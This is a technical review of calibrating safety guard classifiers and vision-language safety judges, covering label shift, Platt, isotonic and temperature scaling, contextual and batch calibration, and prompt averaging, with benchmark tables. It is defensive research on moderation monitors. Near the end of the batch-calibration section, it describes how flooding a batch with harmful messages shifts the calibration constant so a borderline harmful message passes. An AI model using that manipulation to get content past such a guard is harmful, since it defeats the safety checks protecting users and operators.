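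The operator also has to know the new prevalence. A common method estimates it from unlabelled traffic by correcting the scores using a guessed prevalence, taking their average as the next guess, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found this method hard to improve on if the scores are calibrated first. If they are miscalibrated, it isn't guaranteed to find the right prevalence. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimate became less accurate as calibration worsened, though it remained far closer to the truth than making no correction. Isotonic regression can also produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, which the correction cannot change, whatever the prevalence.

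### When more than prevalence changes

The formula makes a strong assumption, called label shift or prior probability shift, that the proportion of harmful inputs changes but the harmful and safe groups each look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from concept shift and from changes that affect everything at once. A disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same fits the assumption well.

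In content moderation, the harmful group often changes as users turn to new kinds of harmful request. Suppose a classifier gave low scores to 90% of safe inputs and 1% of harmful ones in its fitting set, and it now receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A formula that adjusts only for prevalence predicts 10 harmful inputs among about 89,000 with low scores, or one in 8,900. If half of the harmful inputs are of a new kind that the classifier can't tell from safe text, about 455 harmful inputs get low scores, or roughly one in 200 of the low-scoring inputs, although prevalence is still 1%. Raising every score by a constant would correct the low scores but make the high ones less accurate.

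The safe group can change too. Benchmarks such as XSTest include many harmless prompts that look dangerous, and such prompts are probably rarer in ordinary traffic. If the operator's policy defines unsafe content differently from the benchmark, some texts will also have different correct labels, and adjusting for prevalence does not correct for that.

### The three maps on question answering

The clearest direct comparison of the three maps comes from outside safety research. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions). Each model wrote an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, so the scores are stated confidence in an answer, not token probabilities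 for "safe" and "unsafe". Shen fitted each map on 200 questions per benchmark and tested it on the rest.

| | ECE, uncorrected (%) | Temperature (%) | Platt (%) | Isotonic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, science questions | 68.7 | 26.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, misconceptions | 63.1 | 28.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Average of all 22 pairs | 34.3 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

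Temperature scaling did badly on the smallest models because it can't bring confidence below 0.5. Shen proves that if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE must be more than 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the misconception questions correctly, so its ECE had to be above 27.6%, and temperature scaling left it at 28.3%. In eight of the 22 model-benchmark pairs, the fitted temperature reached the top of the search range, and ECE ended between 0.2 and 3 percentage points above its lower bound for each pair.

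Those eight pairs account for most of Platt scaling's advantage. Across the other fourteen, ECE averaged 7.2% with temperature scaling and 5.1% with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling in six of the 22 pairs. Platt scaling slightly worsened Qwen2.5-14B's calibration on the science questions, where there was almost nothing to correct.

Gemma3-1B had a low ECE of 3.0% after Platt scaling, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. The model got 25.5% of the science questions right, and Platt scaling probably achieved the low ECE by giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 25%.

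Isotonic regression matched Platt scaling on ECE but merged many of the scores. The models used 20.2 distinct confidence levels on average. Platt scaling kept them all, while isotonic regression reduced them to an average of 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. A guard's token probabilities take far more distinct values than whole numbers up to 100, so more levels would probably remain, but isotonic regression merges them in the same way.

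In a two-way safety decision, the intercept can also change the verdict. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, its confidence can be corrected to 0.25 without changing the answer. When a guard has only two labels, a corrected unsafe score of 0.25 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.75, so Platt scaling reverses the guard's "unsafe" verdicts where they are usually wrong.

In studies of other tasks, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression matters less than having an intercept. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that the two methods differ in ECE by only one to three points, and that temperature scaling, which has no intercept, is generally ineffective. Platt scaling can still leave a large error, even on familiar data. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026),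 it lowered a Llama 8B model's ECE from 18.3% to 9.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### Results on safety scores

Weng and colleagues provide the main evidence on safety scores. They fitted all three maps on the training split of UnsafeBench, first to scores from a single prompt chosen for its low NLL and then to the average score over 15 prompts. The figures below are calculated from their published average differences and cover seven vision-language models on both the UnsafeBench test split and HoliSafe-Bench.

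| Scorer and measure | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, ECE (%) | 25.4 | 11.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Single prompt, NLL | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 15-prompt average, ECE (%) | 13.6 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 15-prompt average, NLL | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Platt scaling is the safest choice on these numbers. Its intercept lowers the single prompt's ECE by about four points compared with temperature scaling, but makes little difference when scores are averaged over 15 prompts. Isotonic regression has the lowest ECE and the highest NLL of the three maps for both scorers. Corrected scores at or near 0 and 1 would produce that pattern. For example, if the software clips scores at one in a trillion, each input scored at the wrong extreme has an NLL of 27.6, and one such input in every 200 would explain the whole gap to Platt scaling on the single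 prompt.

Weng and colleagues also used cross-validation on the 8,109 training images to choose the map. With a single prompt, they chose the prompt and map together, which gave Platt scaling for five models and isotonic regression for two. With the 15-prompt average, they chose Platt scaling for all seven. They never chose temperature scaling, even though isotonic regression was the only map that really needed that much data.

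The averages in the table combine new images from the benchmark used for fitting with images from another benchmark, so they understate the in-domain gain. They also make the single prompt look better than it is. With Platt scaling, its average NLL on the two benchmarks is 0.67, barely better than the 0.68 of a constant score equal to the training prevalence. This is partly because two of the chosen prompts ranked inputs worse than chance.

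The next closest result comes from a monitor for AI agents that use software tools. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, fitted both maps on 60 examples. Platt scaling cut ECE about 6.5-fold, to 1.3%, and they preferred it because isotonic regression might overfit such a small set. But the result is weak evidence about language models that judge text, because the score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of an agent's plan, such as its length and whether it includes an irreversible step, and the plans are synthetic.

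There appear to be no published results for either map on dedicated guards such as Llama Guard and WildGuard. Liu and colleagues left both out of their audit because, they said, most conventional methods need labelled validation data, which moderators often lack. They tested only temperature scaling as an example of these methods. However, they could have used the same 100 labelled WildGuardMix examples to fit Platt scaling's slope and intercept. The Llama Guard models were biased towards "safe" on WildGuardMix prompts, and an intercept corrects this kind of error. Platt scaling should therefore reduce the 16% to 20% ECE that remained there after temperature scaling, though it is unknown by how much.

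## Contextual and batch calibration, which need no labels

Contextual and batch calibration are meant to correct a guard model's bias towards one label, as the intercept in Platt scaling does, but without labelled examples. They suit moderators who have plenty of traffic but nobody to label it.

Both methods come from prompting research that aimed to raise accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Reordering the four sample reviews in the prompt could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near the end of it, and labels that were common words in the model's training text. These biases mostly shifted all its scores in the same direction. With one prompt, it rated too many reviews as positive, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to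 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared their correction to zeroing a scale before weighing, and noted that matching confidence to accuracy is a different goal.

### Scoring an empty input

To estimate the shift, Zhao and colleagues keep the prompt but replace the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then favour neither label, but in their example GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They divide each label's probability by the probability that label received on the empty input. For a guard, write p₀ for the unsafe score of the empty input and z₀ for its log-odds. The corrected score is

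new p = (p / p₀) / [ p / p₀ + (1 − p) / (1 − p₀) ]

which on the log-odds scale is a subtraction:

new z = z − z₀

Liu and colleagues used a single space as the empty input, and Llama Guard 3 gave it a 90.5% probability of being safe. If the model gives a real input a 90% probability of being safe, dividing by the empty input's probabilities yields 0.90 / 0.905 = 0.994 for "safe" and 0.10 / 0.095 = 1.053 for "unsafe". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 49% and 51%, so the verdict changes to unsafe. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowers a real input's probability of being safe from 99% to 33%. An input with the same raw score as the empty input always gets a corrected score of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, the corrected WildGuard therefore flags everything with a raw unsafe score above 0.005.

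Zhao and colleagues didn't need to rescale the quotients like this, because they only wanted to know which label scored higher. Their general formula uses a softmax, which exponentiates the quotients before rescaling them. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses the proportional version shown here. Both versions give the same labels but different confidence. With the softmax, Llama Guard 3's confidence that an input is safe could never exceed 75%, because its quotient for "safe" is at most 1 / 0.905. Liu and colleagues' formula shows the division but not the rescaling, so their calculation may differ from these worked examples.

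The method adds little computation. The guard's instructions are the same for every input, so the operator has to score the empty input only once.

### Results on prompts

The table shows how each guard scored the space and how the correction changed the guard's calibration. The last two columns leave out SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts.

| Guard model | "Safe" probability of a space (%) | Constant z₀ | ECE, all seven sets (%) | ECE corrected (%) | ECE, five mixed sets (%) | ECE corrected (%) |
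|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | −1.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | −4.5 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | −2.3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | +0.9 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | −0.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | −5.3 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

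Across all seven sets, ECE fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five guards and rose by 9.7 points for WildGuard. Across the five mixed sets, ECE fell for only two of the six guards.

The difference arises because the correction mostly makes a guard stricter or more lenient. Subtracting a negative constant raises every unsafe score, which made five guards stricter. Aegis-Guard-Defensive became more lenient. A stricter guard should look better calibrated on purely harmful prompts and worse on mostly harmless ones. Results on individual datasets fit this explanation almost perfectly. Each cell below gives the ECE before and after the correction.

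| Guard model | SimpleSafetyTests (100% harmful) | HarmBench (100% harmful) | OpenAI Moderation (31% harmful) | ToxicChat (13% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 32.6 → 26.3 | 68.1 → 65.1 | 9.0 → 14.8 | 11.0 → 7.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.5 → 15.0 | 30.3 → 14.8 | 13.7 → 39.4 | 15.9 → 22.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6 → 4.1 | 8.8 → 4.5 | 13.9 → 28.3 | 14.5 → 21.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 9.7 → 17.7 | 50.5 → 58.7 | 30.2 → 15.6 | 20.5 → 9.5 |
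| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 16.5 → 15.3 | 59.4 → 58.5 | 15.7 → 17.6 | 8.2 → 9.2 |
| WildGuard | 4.4 → 0.2 | 6.3 → 0.1 | 33.8 → 58.7 | 19.8 → 39.0 |

Of the 24 changes, 23 go in the expected direction. The exception is the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat, which missed 53% of the toxic prompts and flagged only 1.4% of the others. It was too lenient even for a mostly harmless dataset, so a small push towards "unsafe" helped. WildGuard's ECE of 0.1% on HarmBench reflects only that the corrected guard flagged almost every prompt with near certainty. The same behaviour gave it an ECE of 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are harmless.

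The change in strictness is especially clear in the two Aegis guards. After the correction, Aegis-Guard-Defensive's ECE on each of the seven prompt sets is within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Aegis-Guard-Permissive's, so an operator could have got nearly the same calibration by choosing the permissive version instead.

Liu and colleagues call contextual calibration "impressively effective" for prompt classification. The best evidence is from the WildGuardMix prompts, where all three Llama Guard models lean too far towards "safe". Contextual calibration lowered their ECE from 28.6% to 20.9%, from 26.8% to 15.3%, and from 20.5% to 15.0%. For Llama Guard 2 and 3, it did better than a temperature fitted on 100 labelled WildGuardMix examples, which gave 19.9% and 16.4%. Contextual calibration also had the lowest average prompt ECE of the audit's three methods for four of the six guards.

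The claim is still too strong. The guards that improved lowered their average ECE over the seven sets by less than three points, no guard ended below 15%, and the average over all six guards rose slightly, from 21.1% to 21.5%. For Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard-Permissive, the improvement comes entirely from the two all-harmful sets, where a guard can lower its ECE by flagging everything. WildGuard, which had the lowest average ECE before the correction, was the only guard that got worse overall.

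### Why an empty input is a poor reference

Contextual calibration assumes that a classifier should score an empty input 50:50. That suits film reviews, where "N/A" is neither praise nor criticism, but it doesn't suit chatbot safety, because an empty message is harmless. A guard that gives an empty message a 99.5% probability of being safe is right, and Liu and colleagues themselves write that a guard should logically label an empty response as safe. The correction treats this confidence as bias, so the more confident the guard is that an empty input is safe, the more the correction shifts every other input towards "unsafe".

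The constant also depends on which token stands in for the empty input. When Liu and colleagues replaced the space with the word "unsafe", the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 53.1%. Although "unsafe" carries some content, it isn't a harmful request. Using it as the reference would change the original Llama Guard's constant from −1.1 to +1.5 and make the guard more lenient instead of stricter. Zhao and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by averaging the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. Liu and colleagues calibrated with only the space, so it is unclear how much averaging would help a guard.

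On responses, contextual calibration did more harm than good. Seven of the nine guards got worse.

| Guard model | "Safe" probability of a space (%) | Mean ECE on responses (%) | ECE corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1 | 22.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 24.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | 26.1 | 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
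| HarmBench-Llama | 98.8 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 91.7 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | 89.3 | 11.4 | 33.3 |
| WildGuard | 77.7 | 18.8 | 20.8 |

The five guards that were at least 89% confident about the space all got worse by at least 6.6 points. MD-Judge lost the most, although its constant of −2.1 is about half of Llama Guard 3's −4.4, probably because its raw scores are less extreme. Subtracting −2.1 raises an unsafe score of 0.20 to 0.68, which changes the label, but raises a score of 0.0001 only to 0.0008.

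To get the constant for responses, Liu and colleagues replaced both the user's prompt and the answer with a space. They also paired an empty response with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% with the safe prompts and 16.4% with the unsafe ones, compared with 98.8% when the prompt was empty too. Its bias on an empty response therefore depends mostly on the prompt, so no single constant can represent it.

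*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in other tasks with two input texts. In one, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model favours "yes", and the correction then shifts its predictions on real inputs towards "no". The accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, fell from 81% to 57%. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the same domain, as another method does, gave only 66%.

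### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues proposed batch calibration to avoid empty inputs altogether. The operator runs the guard on a batch of M real inputs and averages their unsafe scores:

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

The average m then takes the place of the empty input's score, so each input's new log-odds are

new z = z − log( m / (1 − m) )

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 13 language tasks. Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. For the larger PaLM 2-L, batch calibration raised the average from 75.2% to 81.1%. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure expected calibration error (ECE).

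The formula adjusts the scores whenever their average differs from 0.5, as if half of the batch were harmful and any other average came from bias in the guard. Suppose every input in a batch is harmful and the guard correctly gives them an average unsafe score of 0.95. An input with a score of 0.95 then gets 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 for "unsafe" and 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 for "safe", so its corrected score is 0.50. An input with a score of 0.90 falls to 0.32, and the guard now labels it safe.

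A mostly harmless batch has the opposite problem. About 13% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, so a perfectly calibrated guard's scores would average about 0.13. Batch calibration would raise a score of 0.13 to 0.50 and a score of 0.05 to 0.26, even though neither needed correction. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a related method, acknowledges that the assumption of balanced labels often fails in realistic cases.

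Liu and colleagues tested batch calibration on guards, treating each whole test set as one batch. Average prompt ECE rose for all six guards, by between 0.6 and 6.9 points. Average response ECE fell for five of the nine guards, by at most 2.8 points. The researchers suspected uneven label shares caused the poor performance, and sorting their results by the share of harmful items supports this.

| Test set | Harmful (%) | Mean ECE, uncorrected (%) | Mean ECE, batch calibration (%) | Guards that improved |
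|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 13 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 0 of 6 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 17 | 20.5 | 25.1 | 2 of 9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 31 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 2 of 6 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 44 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest, prompts | 44 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 4 of 6 |
| HarmBench, responses | 45 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 9 of 9 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 50 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 7 of 9 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 55 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 7 of 9 |
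| Aegis, prompts | 65 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 3 of 6 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 100 | 37.2 | 45.9 | 1 of 6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100 | 16.2 | 35.1 | 0 of 6 |

Batch calibration improved 32 of 39 results on the five sets that are 44% to 55% harmful, but just three of 27 on the two sets with the lowest share of harmful items and the two with only harmful items. Its better results on response sets are therefore probably due mostly to class balance, since three of the four response sets are balanced. On the fourth, it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 7.7% to 22.9%.

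### Putting in the true share of harmful inputs

An operator who knows roughly what share of the batch is harmful can drop the assumption of balance. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, add that share, π, to the formula:

new z = z − log( m / (1 − m) ) + log( π / (1 − π) )

If π is 0.5, the last term is zero and this is ordinary batch calibration. If π equals the guard's average score, the two terms cancel and the scores do not change, which is correct for the perfectly calibrated guard on ToxicChat. The arithmetic is the same as in the prevalence correction for Platt scaling, except that the guard's average score replaces the prevalence in the fitting set. Contextual calibration is also a special case, with empty inputs as the batch and π = 0.5.

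Estienne and colleagues also show that this method is close to a supervised fit. Subtracting the constant once doesn't make the average corrected score exactly equal to π, but repeating the step does, and the result is the same as fitting a logistic regression with its slope fixed at 1. That fit depends on the labels only through their total, so it requires the number of harmful inputs but not which inputs are harmful. In their experiments with GPT-2 XL on four text-classification datasets, a few dozen unlabelled examples were enough.

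This variant is appealing for content moderation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it on guards. The share of harmful inputs in real traffic is also hard to know without labels. An operator could estimate it by labeling a small random sample, but harm is rare in most traffic, so the estimate would be rough. If the true share is 1%, a sample of 300 messages contains three harmful ones on average, and about one sample in 20 contains none.

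### Overconfidence remains

Even on balanced test sets, batch calibration left a mean ECE of 15% to 22%. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds doesn't bring them closer together, so it can't correct general overconfidence. The guard in the earlier example gives every verdict with 99% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. If its accuracy is the same for both labels, subtracting 1 from its log-odds lowers its confidence in "unsafe" verdicts to 97% and raises its confidence in "safe" verdicts to 99.6%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is still more than 13 points, whereas temperature scaling would remove it.

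Weng and colleagues found the same limit with vision-language models. They applied batch calibration to the scores of seven models on two benchmarks, using one prompt chosen at random in advance from their 15. NLL improved in nine of the 14 cases and ECE in only five. On average, NLL fell only from 1.37 to 1.28 and ECE from 23.1% to 22.9%. ECE improved most for Llama 3.2 on UnsafeBench, falling from 26.4% to 16.2%, while Qwen3-VL-4B got worse on both measures on both benchmarks.

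In the two benchmarks, 38% and 43% of examples are unsafe, so the assumption of balanced classes was not far off. The main problem was the classifiers' extreme confidence, which the subtraction did not reduce. After batch calibration, negative log-likelihood (NLL) was above 0.69 in all 14 cases, so a constant score of 0.5 would have given a lower NLL in each.

A shift also can't help when the scores carry no information. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes contextual calibration, batch calibration and several related methods as different ways to choose the log-odds threshold where the label changes. In nine of its test conditions, the centred log-odds carried no information about the input, and in eight of these no threshold repaired the model's predictions.

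### Batch size and changes in traffic

Zhou and colleagues report that about ten unlabelled examples are enough for good accuracy, but this is unlikely to hold for a guard in ordinary use. If 1% of messages are harmful, about 90% of batches of ten contain no harmful message. Suppose a guard gives safe messages an unsafe score of 0.001 and harmful ones 0.99. In a batch of ten safe messages, the average is 0.001, and batch calibration raises every score to 0.50. If one of the ten is harmful, the average is 0.10 and the safe messages' scores become 0.009. A harmless message's corrected score would therefore depend mainly on whether its batch also contained a harmful one.

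Larger batches make the constant more stable but don't remove the bias. In a batch of 1,000 with ten harmful messages, the same safe messages would get a corrected score of 0.08, although the guard separates the two groups perfectly. Liu and colleagues note in their conference slides that choosing a suitable batch size takes a validation set. An operator who has labelled examples could use them to fit an intercept directly.

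Zhou and colleagues propose two refinements. The first computes the constant as a running average over small batches, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a full batch. Each new batch counts as much as each earlier one, so the hundredth has a weight of 1%. This makes the constant steadier over time but slower to follow a real change in traffic. The second refinement multiplies the constant by a strength that the operator chooses using labelled examples, with 0 for no correction and 1 for the full one. With 128 labelled examples per class, this raised average accuracy on the 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. For a guard, a strength near 0 would prevent the worst damage on unbalanced data, but choosing the strength requires labels, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

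For an overconfident guard, the choice between averaging probabilities, as Liu and colleagues do, and averaging log-odds, as Weng and colleagues do, also matters. If 90 inputs have an unsafe score of 0.0001 and 10 have 0.9999, averaging the probabilities gives a constant of −2.2 and averaging the log-odds gives −7.4. With the second constant, an input counts as unsafe at a raw score of only 0.0006.

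Because every input affects the constant, users can also manipulate it. Suppose 1,000 messages have an average unsafe score of 0.05. Batch calibration raises the score of one message from 0.15 to 0.77, and the guard blocks it. An attacker now adds 200 blatantly harmful messages that score 0.99 each. The guard blocks all of them, but the average rises to 0.21, which lowers the first message's calibrated score to 0.40 and lets it pass. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues tested this kind of attack. Operators can prevent it by calculating the constant once, from a trusted sample of past traffic, and keeping it fixed. The constant would then go out of date as traffic changes, just as a fitted temperature or intercept does.

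## Averaging scores over several prompts or several models

The corrections so far all start from a single score, which depends on the wording of the instruction. A temperature or intercept fitted to one wording may therefore not suit another. Averaging the scores from several wordings reduces this dependence and, like batch calibration, requires no labels.

### How much the wording matters

Hu tested the effect on four general-purpose models and three datasets, for twelve cases in total. In four of them, swapping the option letters, so that B flagged an item and A let it pass, changed the model's main error from false alarms to missed harm, or the reverse. All four cases involved Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. On the Ethics dataset, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of benign ones before the swap, and missed 2% and flagged 73% after it.

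Llama-3.1-8B still had more false alarms than misses, but its average false-alarm rate over the three datasets fell from 88% to 37%. Much of its over-flagging therefore came from a bias toward the letter A. Rewording the policy without changing the letters reversed the direction of error in only one case, though it cut Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether six chatbots' answers to 400 HarmBench requests were harmful, using 12 versions of a judging instruction. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Even versions that had the same structure and gave the judge the same kind of role differed by up to 20.1 points. Most of the variation came from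 copyright requests, where the harm rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which wording was most accurate.

Some of this movement could be noise, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, controlled for that by giving 25 judge models each item twice under each of two wordings. On all four tasks, the judges' answers agreed less across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. The tasks included checking facts and rating summaries, but none concerned safety.

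### The mean over K prompts

The operator runs the model on the same input with K different instructions and averages the unsafe scores:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

Suppose an input scores 0.98, 0.70 and 0.05 under three prompts, for a mean of 0.58. The table shows how much each score adds to the NLL for each possible true label.

| | Score | Loss if harmful | Loss if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
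| Prompt 2 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Average of the three losses | – | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| Mean score | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Whichever label is true, the mean score has a lower loss than the three prompts have on average. Jensen's inequality guarantees this. The curve −log q is convex, which means that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so the loss at the average can't exceed the average of the losses:

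−log( (q₁ + … + q_K) / K ) ≤ ( −log q₁ − … − log q_K ) / K

Here q_k is the probability that prompt k assigns to the true label. The inequality holds for every input, and therefore for the NLL of a whole dataset. Averaging over the prompts never gives a higher NLL than the expected NLL from picking one of them at random.

Despite this guarantee, the mean can do worse than the best prompt. If one prompt gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on every input and another gives it 0.01, the mean is 0.50 and its NLL is 0.69, far worse than the first prompt's 0.01. But if each prompt gives the true label 0.99 on half of the inputs and 0.01 on the other half, and they fail on opposite halves, the mean's NLL is still 0.69 while each prompt's is 2.31. Whether averaging beats the best prompt therefore depends on whether the prompts make their confident errors on different inputs.

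Averaging scores over several prompts is not guaranteed to reduce expected calibration error (ECE). The mean score is never more confident than the individual prompts are on average, and the gap is largest where the prompts disagree. This helps when the prompts are overconfident, but averaging well-calibrated prompts can produce underconfident scores. Suppose half of all inputs are harmful, and two calibrated prompts that rely on independent evidence both give a score of 0.80. Each score means odds of 4 to 1, so together they imply odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, but the mean stays at 0.80.

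Averaging scores over both letter orders could also remove a bias toward one answer letter. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of flagging in one order, it subtracts the same amount in the other, so averaging the log-odds cancels it. For example, if the unbiased log-odds are 1 and the bias adds or subtracts 4, the two scores are 0.99 and 0.05. Averaging their log-odds recovers the unbiased score of 0.73, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.52, which leads to the same label but with much less confidence. Hu swapped the letters only as a stress test and reports no averaged scores.

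### Fifteen prompts and seven vision-language models

Weng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety scores. They tested seven vision-language models from five families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. These were general-purpose models following a prompt, not trained guard models. Each model was tested on the 2,037 test images of UnsafeBench and the 4,031 image-text pairs in HoliSafe-Bench, giving 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The study used 15 prompts, of which five allowed only the label U or S, five allowed a short explanation after the label, and five allowed a continuation in a set format.

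The 15 scores for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the pair. Differences in wording within the groups of five accounted for 87% of the variance, so the permitted output format mattered much less. The prompts also produced overconfident scores. For the prompt with the median NLL, average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 points higher than accuracy.

The table compares the NLL of the mean score with the median NLL of the 15 prompts and with that of the best prompt, which Weng and colleagues picked using the test labels.

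| Model | UnsafeBench, median | UnsafeBench, best | UnsafeBench, mean score | HoliSafe, median | HoliSafe, best | HoliSafe, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.87 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 2.37 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.51 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
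| Gemma-3-12B | 2.47 | 1.72 | 0.65 | 3.26 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Average | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

The mean beat the best prompt on every pair except Qwen3-VL-30B on HoliSafe-Bench (13 of 14). On ECE, the mean beat the best prompt on ten pairs, and the other four all involved Qwen3-VL-30B or MiniCPM-V-4.5. Averaged over all pairs, ECE was 25% for the median prompt, 17% for the best prompt and 14% for the mean.

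Much of this gain comes from making the scores less extreme, because averaging hardly improved the ranking of inputs. The mean had a higher AUROC than the median prompt on only nine of the 14 pairs. Averaging removed many of the most confident errors, but the mean still had a higher (worse) NLL than a constant score equal to the training prevalence for one model on UnsafeBench and for five of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench.

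Averaging over prompts also leaves in place the errors that all the prompts share. In the tenth of inputs with the least variation between prompts, 13% to 40% of the verdicts were wrong, even though the prompts nearly always agreed for most models. In the tenth with the most variation, 44% to 53% were wrong. The second range partly follows from arithmetic, because when 15 prompts split almost evenly between two labels, about half must be wrong.

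Both benchmarks contain far more harmful items than typical chatbot traffic, so Weng and colleagues reweighted them to make 5% of the items harmful. On 12 of the 14 pairs, the mean still had a clearly lower NLL than the prompt with the lowest NLL on the training data. Its ECE was clearly lower on ten pairs and clearly higher on the other four. Averaging can worsen calibration when nearly all inputs are safe, because it pulls their scores up towards the middle.

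### How to average and how many prompts to use

Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the scores without labels. The plain average of the probabilities had the lowest NLL on 12 of the 14 pairs. Averaging the log-odds and taking the median both did much worse. With log-odds, one extreme score can outweigh the others. If three prompts give 0.999999, 0.10 and 0.10, the average probability is 0.40, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.96. The median ignores how far apart the scores are, so it stays extreme whenever most prompts give confident but wrong scores.

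They also evaluated every possible subset of several sizes.

| Prompts in the mean | Median NLL of the subsets | Middle 80% of subsets | Median ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.17 to 2.07 | 25.2 |
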